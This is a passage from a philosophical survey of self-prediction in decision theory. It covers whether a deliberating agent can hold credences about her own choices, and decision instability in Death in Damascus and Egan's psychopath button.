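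Marušić may still be right that a decision one expects to abandon is in some way half-hearted. But the smoker can use her predictions without becoming half-hearted. If she expects to give in when there are cigarettes in the house, she can throw them out.

### Pierre and his friend's secret

Predictions can also serve as excuses. In another of White's examples, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and is almost certain to reveal this one eventually. He reasons that he might as well do it now, while it will make him more popular. If he is right about himself, telling now has a better outcome than telling later for no benefit. The person who emails her mother instead of calling also chooses a second-best option because she expects to behave badly, but most of us would excuse her and not Pierre.

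White explains the difference by comparing three courses of action in each case. In the mother case, the best is to call and be kind, the second-best is to email, and the worst is to call and be cruel. In Pierre's case, the best is to keep the secret, the second-best is to reveal it now and benefit, and the worst is to reveal it later without benefit. A reason for preferring the second-best to the worst counts only if it is not also a reason for preferring the second-best to the best. The daughter's wish to avoid hurting her mother counts, because it favours an email over a cruel call but not over a kind one. Pierre's wish to be popular does not count, because it also favours telling now over keeping the secret. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint, since it forbids people to profit from their own predicted failings. It also rules out eating a cheesy pizza on the grounds that one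 will never stick to one's diet anyway.

The constraint allows Pierre to act on the prediction for other reasons. He may be justified in revealing the secret now if he expects that it will otherwise slip out when it would do his friend much more harm. The wish to protect his friend's reputation passes White's test because it does not count against keeping the secret. Procrastinate passes for the same reason if he declines so that a colleague can write the review. But any enjoyment he gets from not having a deadline can't help justify declining, since it would also favour declining over writing the review himself.

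The constraint does not fully account for responsible self-prediction. White imagines Patty, a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her $10. She is not using her weakness to get something she ought to give up, since saving money is compatible with quitting. But the packet makes it easier for her to relapse. Keeping an expensive ashtray for the same reason would be less objectionable, because it would hardly affect whether she smokes. White is unsure whether this calls for another rule. The extra chance of quitting might simply be worth more than $10, and then comparing expected utilities would already give the right answer.

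If Patty makes no plan, she still has to decide whether to smoke when temptation comes. She may persuade herself for a while that smoking is the better choice, or smoke while believing that she shouldn't. In either case, her earlier prediction comes true because she makes a bad decision. Hieronymi sees this as ordinary weakness of will and thinks Patty's prediction makes it no more puzzling.

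## Whether an agent who is deciding can assign probabilities to her own options

Ruth might be 97 per cent confident, rather than certain, that she will take the ten, and some philosophers object even to that. Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for views of this kind. He and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of what Rabinowicz calls the strong thesis, that an agent who is deciding cannot assign any probabilities to her own options. The weak thesis rules out only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

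In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi objects to the wording of the weak thesis, partly because Ruth can be certain that she will take one note or the other, so at least one prediction about her choice has a probability of 1. Also, a probability of 0 does not always rule something out. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a series in which it never settles there is still possible. Levi therefore prefers to say that someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility.

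The strong thesis allows conditional probabilities, such as the probability that Ruth takes the ten given that it is genuine. It is also usually restricted to present choices, and Ledwig (2005) defends this restriction in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*. A small game from Rabinowicz shows why the restriction matters. X can stop at once, and then both players get 9. If X goes on, Y can stop, which leaves both with 0, or pass the move back to X, who then chooses between 0 and 10 for both of them. If X is sure that Y will pass the move back, he should go on only if he is more than 90 per cent confident that he will then pick the 10. So X needs some view about his own later choice to make his first move sensibly.

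### A ticket on one's own choice

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains, and Ruth would be equally willing to buy it or sell it for $3. Her betting rate for rain is then 3/10, and this approach takes that rate to be her credence. As long as the sums are small, the rate should stay the same whatever the ticket pays.

Suppose Ruth has to choose between a $10 note and nine $1 coins, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $5 if she takes the coins. If she buys the ticket for p dollars and takes the coins, she ends up with 9 + 5 − p = 14 − p dollars. If she refuses it and takes the note, she has $10. So she should buy the ticket at any price below $4 and then take the coins. That $4 limit on a $5 ticket suggests a betting rate of 0.8. But before the offer she may have thought it very unlikely that she would take the coins, and she buys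 the ticket because it makes the coins the better choice.

The rate also changes with the size of the prize, because the most she would pay is the prize minus the $1 by which the note beats the coins. She would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $2, a rate of 0.5, and up to $99 for one that pays $100, a rate of 0.99. But she would pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $5 if she takes the *note*, a rate of 1, since she can buy it and then take the note as she would have done anyway. The rates for the two $5 tickets add up to 1.8, although she can't take both the note and the coins.

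In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) argued on these grounds that bets on one's own actions reveal no probabilities. Whether an agent accepts such a bet depends only on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds. In Ruth's case, any gain above $1 is enough for her to accept.

Rabinowicz points out that this argument needs an extra assumption. Ruth should pay $3.90 for the ticket only if she is sure that she will then take the coins, because otherwise she might lose her money. If she is sure of this because she is sure she will act rationally, she can usually work out which action is rational, and the weak thesis rules out being certain that she will do it. A more careful version of the argument assumes only that she will probably take the coins once she has the ticket. The offer then raises the probability that she takes them, so a bet can't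 measure the probability she started with.

This version threatens to rule out credences about later choices too, because a ticket on what Ruth will do next week would also give her a reason to do it. Rabinowicz considers a fix in which she forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it. The ticket then can't influence what she does next week, so the price she is willing to pay can reveal her credence. A defender of the strong thesis can add that forgetting doesn't help with a choice she makes while buying the ticket, because she has no time to forget.

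### Levi's argument from empty principles

Levi takes the last point further. If Ruth chooses whether to buy a ticket and what to take at the same time, she really has four options. Here is what each is worth if the ticket costs p dollars and pays $5 when she takes the note:

| | She takes the note | She takes the coins |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket | 15 − p | 9 − p |
| She refuses the ticket | 10 | 9 |

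At any price up to $5, buying the ticket and taking the note is at least as good as anything else she can do. Her betting rate for taking the note is therefore 1. If her betting rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will take the note, so by the weak thesis taking the coins is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every decision. The only options left would be those a rational agent might choose, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi finds this unacceptable and concludes that a deliberating agent should not assign such credences to her options.

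Rabinowicz described Spohn and Levi as trying to show that an agent can't have betting rates for her options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". Levi complained in 2007 that this misreported them both. He held that an agent can coherently have credences in her options. An inconsistency arises only if those credences also fix her betting rates and we insist that principles of choice should sometimes rule out an available option. Someone could give up that second requirement without contradiction. Levi admitted that his earlier presentations never stated the assumption about betting rates, and he didn't blame Rabinowicz for missing it.

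Rabinowicz also denies that the argument establishes a betting rate of 1. The table shows that Ruth would buy a $5 ticket *together with* taking the note, but not that she would buy it on its own, since at that price she can't gain anything and will lose $5 if she ends up with the coins. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that buying the ticket and taking the note is one option under Ruth's control, so there is no room for doubt about whether she will take the note. If she considers the ticket by itself, as a bet on something that may or may not happen, she is no longer deliberating about the note.

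### What the failure of betting shows

Rabinowicz largely accepts that reply. If credences are betting rates, then an agent has none for the options she is choosing between. But he takes this as a reason not to equate credences with betting rates. Betting is only one way of acting on a belief, and it isn't a good measure of the belief when the offer of a bet changes that belief.

In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Wagers can't elicit Ruth's credences in her options in the usual way, but this only makes the credences hard to measure and doesn't make them incoherent.

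This seems the right response to the betting argument. Bets on outside events can go wrong in a similar way, because we may suspect that the person offering the bet knows something we don't. We deal with this by imagining a bookmaker with no private information, and we don't conclude that nobody had an opinion before the offer. The argument also assumes that Ruth has already worked out that the note is worth 10 and the coins 9. Much of real deliberation happens earlier, when an agent is still working out what her options are worth and has more reason to be unsure what she will choose.

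Rabinowicz describes a kind of bet that could reveal an option-credence. Ruth is asked to agree to buy or sell, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays $5 if she takes the coins. The other party will choose whether she buys or sells, and she has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no extra reason to take the coins or to leave them. Suppose her credence that she will take them is 0.2. At a price of $1, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0, so she can safely agree. At $2, buying has an expected value of −$1, and at 50 cents, selling has an expected value of −50 cents. If she cares about the worst expected value she might face, she will agree only at $1, which is 0.2 of the prize. This depends on a controversial rule for choosing under complete uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she should refuse at every price. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty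 is rare in practice.

Someone who shares Frank Ramsey's view of credence could still defend the strong thesis. In the 1920s, Ramsey proposed to define degrees of belief by the choices they lead people to make. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) compare his model to a bank of switches. The agent sets each switch by accepting or refusing a gamble, and the pattern of settings reveals what she believes. But a gamble on how she will set one of the switches just adds a reward for setting it that way, so it reveals nothing about her beliefs. In this model, then, she has no credences in her present options. Liu and Price add that we can easily extend the model to include some, for example by giving her a phone that predicts her behaviour and counting its probabilities as hers. Whether the strong thesis is true then depends on which model we choose.

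### Whether option-credences have any use

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he thinks explains why the strong thesis seems so plausible. When Ruth worked out what a possibly forged ten was worth, she didn't use her credence that she would *take* it. She picks the option she likes best, however likely she was to pick it. If probabilities for her options play no role in her decision, there seems to be no point in saying she has them. Levi agrees, calling them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

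Rabinowicz replies that something can be useless without doing any harm. If Ruth was 97 per cent confident at breakfast that she would take the ten, based on her long record of preferring more money, she still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, so there seems to be no reason for her credence to disappear. The philosopher Howard Sobel commented to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupts us while we are deciding and asks what we will probably do, we often find that we already have an opinion, and it would be strange to claim that the question created it.

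Option-credences might also help Ruth deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that if an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose it, she can spend less time on it. This saves effort but is risky, because she may be unlikely to choose an option only because she never gives it proper thought. Her credences may also change as she leans one way or the other, and in some decisions this changes which option looks best. Spohn objected that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, not to decision theory. That may be a good reason to leave option-credences out of decision theory, but it is no reason to think that people don't have them while deliberating.

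Joyce agrees with Spohn that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own options play no part in *justifying* her choice, but thinks we need them to explain how she comes to make it. To see taking the note as under her control, Ruth has to believe that she will take it if she decides to and won't if she doesn't. So if she is 90 per cent confident that she will decide to take it, she must be 90 per cent confident that she will take it. On Joyce's account, deliberation is a process in which this confidence changes. It grows as the note comes to look better than the coins, and she has made up her mind when she is certain that she will take the note.

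This sounds like wishful thinking, since Ruth becomes more confident about what she will do without learning anything new about herself. Joyce answers, following David Velleman, that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. As Ruth becomes more confident that she will decide to take the note, her confidence is evidence that she will. This answer works well for Ruth, who only has to reach out her hand, but it is less convincing for someone trying to give up smoking. The smoker may be certain that she has *decided* to quit, but her decision doesn't guarantee that she will.

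### Missing credences

The strong thesis also leaves gaps in what an agent believes, and these gaps can spread. Suppose Ruth thinks she would be more likely to take the ten if it were genuine, because she might notice a flaw without being aware of it. Her credence that it is genuine is 0.9 given that she takes it, and 0.4 given that she takes the five. If her overall credence that it is genuine is 0.7, the rules of probability fix her credence x that she will take the ten:

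0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.7, so x = 0.6.

If she can't have a credence in taking the ten, she must give up one of the other three numbers. The obvious one to give up is the 0.7, but without it she can't calculate what the ten is worth. Spohn and Levi both accept that the thesis extends to anything that depends probabilistically on the agent's options. Levi even concludes that Newcomb's problem, which has this structure, is not a proper decision problem.

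In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek treats such gaps as a serious problem for the thesis. In his example, a man is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. According to the thesis, he can't have any credence that she will worry. Hájek groups the arguments for the thesis under agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and rejects the main ones in each group. One agency argument is that people who predict their own choices fail to respect their own freedom. Hájek replies that a bookmaker can offer odds on what someone will do without disrespecting her freedom, and that we can likewise predict our own later choices.

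He also argues that someone who is deciding is uncertain what she will do, and since probability is our best theory of uncertainty, anyone who would forbid her to use it has the burden of proof. On the usual view, he adds, she should change her credences only when she gets new evidence, but the thesis implies that she loses her credences about what she will do when she starts deliberating and regains them when she stops. His final objection is that the thesis conflicts with the principle that our present credence should match what we expect our later credence to be. A diner can be 50 per cent confident this afternoon that he will order red wine, while knowing that at seven o'clock he will be deliberating and so, according to the thesis, will have no credence about it.

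Hájek also imagines someone who studies a stranger's decision in detail, forms credences about what the stranger will choose, and then discovers that she is the stranger. It would be odd if she then had to give up those credences. People usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because they can also tell which way they are inclined.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Their main example is Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting that she is still 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but no other number would be right either. A policeman who doesn't know about the new evidence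 can have a definite credence while Marple does not. For now, she also has no definite credence that the butler will strike again, so a gap in one credence can lead to gaps in others in ordinary cases too.

Real people take time to update, so this is a good reply to the complaint that gaps would wreck the theory of probability. But Marple's 75 per cent is out of date because she has learned something new, whereas Ruth has learned nothing new when she begins to compare the notes. The example therefore doesn't explain why Ruth should suspend a credence that still fits her evidence. Liu and Price recognise that they need to say what is special about deliberation.

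### Answering by deciding

Their answer is transparency, an idea they take from Richard Moran, who credits the term to Roy Edgley. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you usually look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. You treat the question about your belief as a question about the weather, and by answering that, you find out what you believe. You can't do this with another person's beliefs, or with the beliefs you held yesterday, for which you need evidence about that person or your past self.

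Moran thinks the same holds for action. Asked "What are you going to do now?", you normally consider what would be best and then decide. You learn what you will do by deciding. Liu and Price conclude that, while you are deciding, you find out what you will do in this way instead of predicting it from evidence.

They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision, and the second for a prediction, which the guest regularly gets wrong. After a week, the owner sarcastically asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it *today*. The guest can answer the second question only by answering the first again.

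The guest might also struggle with the second question for less interesting reasons. He may be unable to think about two things at once, his expectations may be changing too quickly to be worth reporting, or the question may be pointless as soon as he has decided. Liu and Price regard these as facts about how people happen to work, and a phone that predicted his order could get around at least the first. They think transparency is more fundamental, because it comes from the guest's responsibility for the decision. The phone does not share that responsibility, so on their view its forecast is not the guest's own credence.

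Transparency explains why it is odd to answer a request for a decision with a forecast, but it is less clear that it stops the guest from having a forecast. Moran says that a person may have "a purely predictive basis for knowing what he will do", and claims only that we normally know by deciding. If the guest looks at his phone, sees that he orders toast on 80 per cent of mornings, and believes that today is no different, he has an evidence-based belief about what he will order. He still has to decide, just like the woman who trusts her friend's forecast about the adoption.

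The forecast may even be useful to Hájek's traveller before he decides. Suppose he would need a vaccination only for Iraq, and it costs $50 today or $200 at the last minute, sums too small to affect where he goes. He should pay today if his credence that he will choose Iraq is above one quarter. Levi could say that the traveller is treating the destination as a later choice while he decides about the vaccination, which the thesis allows. But this makes the thesis much less important, though more plausible, because it then applies only while he is weighing up the two countries, and he can go back to his credences whenever he turns to something else.

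### Whether Joyce disagrees with Levi

Liu and Price think that Joyce in substance accepts the thesis, although he presents himself as an opponent of it. Ramsey thinks that an intention is not a belief, and that someone has evidence about what she will do only once she has formed an intention. But Joyce thinks that intentions partly consist of self-fulfilling beliefs about one's own actions. So when he says that deliberation requires prediction, he means by "prediction" what Ramsey and Levi would call forming an intention, and Levi doesn't deny that people form intentions while they deliberate.

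Liu and Price also point to Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis, which he defended in 2007. According to this thesis, a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price see this as the crowding-out thesis under another name, and think transparency explains it better than self-fulfilling belief does. They imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, but that gives us no reason to ignore evidence, before the toss, that the coin is biased. So an agent's belief making itself true can't be the whole reason she may ignore evidence against it.

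Liu and Price are right that much of this dispute is about words, but they also have a real disagreement with Joyce. He says only that a deliberating agent *need not* follow the evidence about her own behaviour. They suggest that this is too weak and that she can't follow it, because by deliberating she has stopped treating the question as one about evidence. On Joyce's view, Ruth may either set her computer's forecast aside or keep it in mind while she deliberates, whereas Liu and Price think she has to set it aside.

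### Hard choices

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova defends a position between the two sides. She is mainly interested in difficult actions, unlike having toast, which a person who decides to do it nearly always does. Following Marušić, she compares a marathon runner who has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions with another whose 30 per cent chance of running depends on a lottery for places. Like him, she thinks the first runner should not treat her chances as the second does, because the first runner's success is up to her. Vavova adds that treating her chances this way may itself cause the first runner to fail.

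Vavova's more pressing example is a woman considering a career in philosophy, where by one estimate women held only 16.6 per cent of full-time faculty jobs. Like the smoker who wants to quit, she must either believe against her evidence or make a resolution that seems insincere. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not crowd it out. The woman should use the statistics to plan, for instance by finding people who will support her through difficult periods, but the statistics should not have the same significance for her as for an onlooker.

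Vavova sketches two ways this might work. The first runner might accept that her objective chance of success is 30 per cent and still be more than 30 per cent confident that she will succeed, because success is up to her. This violates the widely accepted principle that our credences should match the objective chances we know about. Alternatively, she might keep her estimate at 30 per cent but be less sure of it than the second runner is.

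Neither sketch explains why someone's track record should be less informative when the action is up to her. A bookmaker who relied on that record could do quite well. A simpler explanation is that both runners should start with a credence of 30 per cent, but the first can do more to change it. She can find a training partner, which raises both her chances and her credence. This explanation preserves Vavova's practical advice without needing a special rule for credences about oneself.

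### What the dispute is about

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same terms differently. Ruth has no credences about her present options if a credence is a disposition to bet, but the betting argument doesn't rule them out if a credence is a degree of confidence. If intentions are partly beliefs, she predicts her choice as she makes it; otherwise, she predicts it afterwards. Some writers use "deliberation" for the whole period before a decision and others for the moment of choosing, so they can give opposite answers about the same person.

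Joyce and Levi also have a real disagreement about whether a forecast based on evidence can properly affect the choice it is about. Both hold that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it." But a forecast can matter indirectly. If Ruth's inclination to take the five is evidence that the ten is forged, it bears on what she would get by taking the ten. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that an agent should take account of what she is likely to do whenever it is relevant to what her actions would cause. Levi can't accept this, because he denies that credences in one's options may help determine what those options are worth.

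## Decisions that change once the agent predicts them

Ruth took her computer's surprising forecast as a sign that the ten was forged. That made the five the better choice, so her new values agreed with the forecast and she had no reason to reconsider. In other problems, every forecast an agent makes of her own choice gives her a reason to choose differently. Some decision theorists have developed theories for these cases. Like Joyce, they allow an agent to have credences in her present options. They also let her feed those credences back into her deliberation until the credences stop changing.

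### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which also introduced causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day, as planned. In the version that Gibbard and Harper analyse, Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead using very reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book lists the city he is in.

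Suppose that the predictions are 99 per cent accurate whichever city the man chooses, and that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there and Death predicted it, or if the man stays and Death got it wrong. The probability of this is

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q.

Nothing the man does now can alter the book, so causal decision theory treats Death's location as settled. Staying in Damascus is then worth the probability that Death is in Aleppo, which is 0.01 + 0.98q. Going to Aleppo is worth the probability that Death is in Damascus, which is 0.99 − 0.98q. If the man is 90 per cent confident that he will flee (q = 0.9), staying is worth about 0.89 and fleeing about 0.11. If he is 90 per cent confident that he will stay, the figures are reversed. Whichever city he thinks he is more likely to choose, the other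 is worth more, and the two are equal only at q = 0.5.

Now suppose that the journey costs him 0.1. Going to Aleppo is worth 0.89 − 0.98q, and the two cities are equally good when

0.89 − 0.98q = 0.01 + 0.98q, so q = 0.88/1.96 ≈ 0.45.

At this point he thinks Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, and the extra danger of staying there exactly offsets the travel cost he would save. For a travel cost of c, this balance occurs when his probability of travelling is (0.98 − c)/1.96, so he could settle on staying only if the journey cost nearly as much as his life is worth.

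Keeping the self-prediction out of his deliberation, as dadadarren's ban requires, would not help, because he would still need some opinion about where Death is. If he started by thinking Death was probably in Damascus, he would go to Aleppo and very probably die there.

### Ratifiability

In the 1980s Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for decisions of this kind. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an option and works out what she would then believe. The decision is ratifiable if, given those beliefs, the option is still at least as good as the alternatives. The test requires deciding and acting to be separate, since she has to ask whether it would be better to do something other than what she decided. Jeffrey used it to defend evidential decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists can also use it with their own way of calculating an option's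 value.

Ruth's decision to take a genuine ten is ratifiable, because the ten is still worth more once she has decided to take it. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he has decided on Aleppo, he is almost sure that Death is there, so Aleppo is worth 0.01 and Damascus 0.99. If he has decided on Damascus, Aleppo is worth 0.99, or 0.89 after the travel cost. Whichever city he decides on is then worth less than the other, so the test doesn't help him choose.

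One suggestion is that the man toss a coin. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that a 50-50 mixture of the two actions is ratifiable even though neither action is. But this may change the problem, because if Death can't predict the coin, the man's chance of survival rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Paul Weirich therefore imagined a Death who knows when the man has used a coin and hunts him down wherever he is, so the man has to decide without one.

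### Deliberation in small steps

Brian Skyrms, who began developing his theory in 1982, describes deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly adjusts her credences. In the Damascus case it works like this:

1. The man starts with some credence that he will go to Aleppo.
2. He works out from this how likely Death is to be in each city. His opinion of Death's accuracy stays the same.
3. He calculates what each city is worth, and what his present state of indecision is worth, which is the average of the two values weighted by how likely he is to choose each city.
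4. He raises his credence in any option that is worth more than this average.
5. He goes back to the second step with his new credences, and stops when they no longer change.

If he starts 90 per cent confident that he will flee, his state of indecision is worth about 0.19. Damascus is worth 0.89, so he should become more confident that he will stay. Skyrms describes rules of this kind as ones that "seek the good". They don't fix how large each adjustment should be. Suppose the man always changes his credence by a quarter of the difference between the two values:

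| Round | Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

His credence approaches 0.5. If he changed it by three quarters of the difference, it would overshoot, going from 0.90 to 0.31, then 0.59, then 0.46, but it would still approach the balance. If he changed it by 1.1 times the difference, the swings would grow until he alternated between being certain of one city and being certain of the other. Armendt notes that someone who adjusts continuously is sure to reach the balance in this problem, and that someone who adjusts in jumps can reach it too if the jumps shrink.

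### Must the agent reach the balance?

Later writers disagree about what the balance is for. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. The man would break this maxim by deciding on either city, because he would wish he had chosen the other as soon as he took account of his decision. Arntzenius therefore requires a rational agent's credences to be in balance when she finishes deliberating. He regards Skyrms's process as a "crutch" for seeing that a balance exists, because an ideally rational person would never start with the wrong credences.

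Arntzenius's proof that a balance exists uses a theorem about fixed points, which here are credences that an updating rule leaves unchanged. With two options, the rule raises the man's credence in going if he is certain that he will stay, and lowers it if he is certain that he will go. If the change varies continuously with his credence, it must be zero at some credence in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of options and situations. The proof fails for some strange predictors, such as one who pays an agent only if she ends up uncertain what she will do, but Arntzenius thinks the laws of physics probably rule out such predictors.

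Joyce reaches a similar position from the requirement, as Armendt describes it, that an agent use all the relevant information freely available to her before she decides. Each round of deliberation gives the man more information about what he is likely to do, and so about where Death is. He should keep deliberating until he can learn nothing more this way, which happens at the balance. He then picks a city, as he might with any two tied options.

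Armendt adds no such requirement. On his view, causal decision theory at every stage favours whichever option is best by the agent's current beliefs. If the man has to decide after the first round of the table, he should stay in Damascus, and if he reaches the balance, he may do either. This seems the most realistic of the three accounts, since thinking takes time and the exact balance could be very hard to work out in a less tidy problem. The practical difference is small, as Armendt says. Joyce would also let the man stop early if thinking took too much time or effort, and anyone who recognises this kind of problem can save effort by just picking.

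### The psychopath button

Andy Egan devised several cases that he took to refute causal decision theory. In the best known, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them gone but would much rather live than die, and he believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press it.

Arntzenius gives the case numbers. Johnny's pressing the button is worth −100 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 at first, but it would be 0.9 if he pressed and 0 if he didn't. With his initial credence, pressing is worth

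0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9,

so causal decision theory favours pressing. Once he is sure that he will press, it is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he should leave the button alone. But if he is sure that he will leave it alone, he is also sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10. Neither decision is ratifiable.

The two options are equally good when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, because 1/11 × (−100) + 10/11 × 10 = 0. Since this credence is always 0.9 times his credence that he will press, the balance comes at 10/99, or about 10 per cent. (Arntzenius prints slightly different fractions, but these are the ones that follow from his figures.)

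When Johnny has finished deliberating, causal decision theory no longer recommends pressing the button. This only partly answers Egan's objection, because Egan thinks leaving the button alone is *better*, and the theory now rates the two options as equally good. Armendt suggests that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. He discusses a similar case of Egan's in which Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. She knows that most people who try to shoot someone have a brain lesion that also spoils their aim. When she imagines shooting, she expects to miss and decides against it. But if she went on thinking, she would see that holding back suggests she doesn't have the lesion, which makes shooting look better again.

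This explains well why people overlook the instability, but it is less clear that it explains the whole intuition. Suppose that many people in Johnny's position each pressed with a probability of 10/99. Nine out of ten of those who pressed would die, and the group's average result would be about −9, compared with 0 for a group that never pressed. A causal decision theorist can reply that those who die were psychopaths already, and that anyone who isn't a psychopath gives up 10 by not pressing. But causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb-type problems already make against the theory. That seems largely right, although Newcomb's problem doesn't make the agent change his mind.

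Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. On that view, the theory evaluates forming the intention to press.

### What the balance is worth

A more serious difficulty is that the balance can make the man's prospects look far better than they are. When q is 0.5, each city is worth 0.5 by the causal calculation. But throughout his deliberation his credence that he will survive is only 0.01, because that is his chance of surviving in whichever city he chooses. The 0.5 is the chance that a given city is safe, averaged over cases in which he goes there and cases in which he doesn't.

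The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into an objection in conversation with Joyce. Suppose that, as part of the same decision, the man can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At the balance, he values the ticket at 0.5 × $11 = $5.50, so he buys it, but it will return only 11 cents on average. If the seller waits until the man has picked a city and taken account of his choice, the man won't pay more than 11 cents for the ticket.

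The same problem arises if the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict, but using it lowers the value of his outcome by 0.1. Tossing it is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The probabilities of Death being in each city add up to 1, so going to one city or the other is always worth at least 0.5, and causal decision theory never favours the coin. The blog post *Dicing with death* accepts that a causal decision-maker who reaches the balance will be certain not to toss it. He would then choose a 1 per cent chance of survival over a 50 per cent chance.

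Evidential decision theory avoids both mistakes. It values each city at 0.01, less any travel cost, so the man tosses the coin if there is one and otherwise stays in Damascus. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival to both evidential and causal decision theory, agrees that he should obviously save the fare. It objects that the causal reasoner treats Death as able to predict everything he does except his final decision. A causal decision theorist can answer that the book is already written, and that a friend who had read it would tell the man which city was safe. This is true, but the man has no such friend, and his only evidence about what the book says is his own choice.

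Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that causal decision theory wrongly favours a gamble in similar cases where the agent also has a safe option. For example, the man might have a refuge that guarantees him an outcome worth 0.4. Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the theory has this result only if the agent is neutral about risk. A cautious agent might square the probability of a good outcome before using it as a weight. At the balance each city would then be worth 0.25, less than the refuge, so he would choose the refuge.

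Solomon claims only that this sometimes justifies playing safe. For example, a refuge worth 0.2 would still rank below a city in which the man expects to die. The coin would be worth even less than before, at 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Risk aversion can lead him to choose the refuge, but it doesn't correct the figure of 0.5 that made the cities look attractive.

The instability may be difficult to remove without giving up a principle that seems hard to deny. Suppose an agent's choice has no effect on whether some event happens, and two options are equally good if it doesn't happen. According to the principle, she should then rank the options by how they compare if it does. Causal decision theory satisfies this principle. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given some minimal assumptions, a theory that satisfies it will sometimes give advice that changes as the agent makes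 up her mind.

### Where deliberation stops

In the Damascus case, the man's starting credence doesn't affect the balance he approaches, as long as his adjustments are not too large. In other problems, it determines which option he settles on. Suppose he is trying to meet a friend, who goes to whichever city she predicts he will choose and is right 99 per cent of the time. Meeting in Aleppo is worth 1, meeting in Damascus 0.6, and missing each other 0. If q is his credence that he will choose Aleppo, the expected utility of going there is 0.01 + 0.98q, and that of going to Damascus is 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.98q). The two are equal when q is about 0.37. If he starts above that, he grows more confident that he will choose Aleppo and ends there with an expected utility of 0.99. If he starts below it, he ends in Damascus with 0.59. Both end points are ratifiable, and which one he reaches could depend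 on a whim at the start.

Arntzenius deals with this by requiring an ideally rational person to be at the balance with the highest utility, which here means being certain that he will go to Aleppo. He can require this because he no longer treats deliberation as a process with a starting point. But the requirement is odd for a causal decision theorist. If the man is almost certain that he will go to Damascus, he is almost certain that his friend is already there, and becoming confident that he will go to Aleppo would not change where she is. Preferring that state of mind because of what it indicates about where she is looks very much like evidential reasoning.

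*Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) argues that the description of a decision problem sometimes doesn't determine even the general character of the deliberation it leads to. In such cases we can't say where a rational agent's deliberation will end without further assumptions about how she deliberates.

### Whether the man is still choosing

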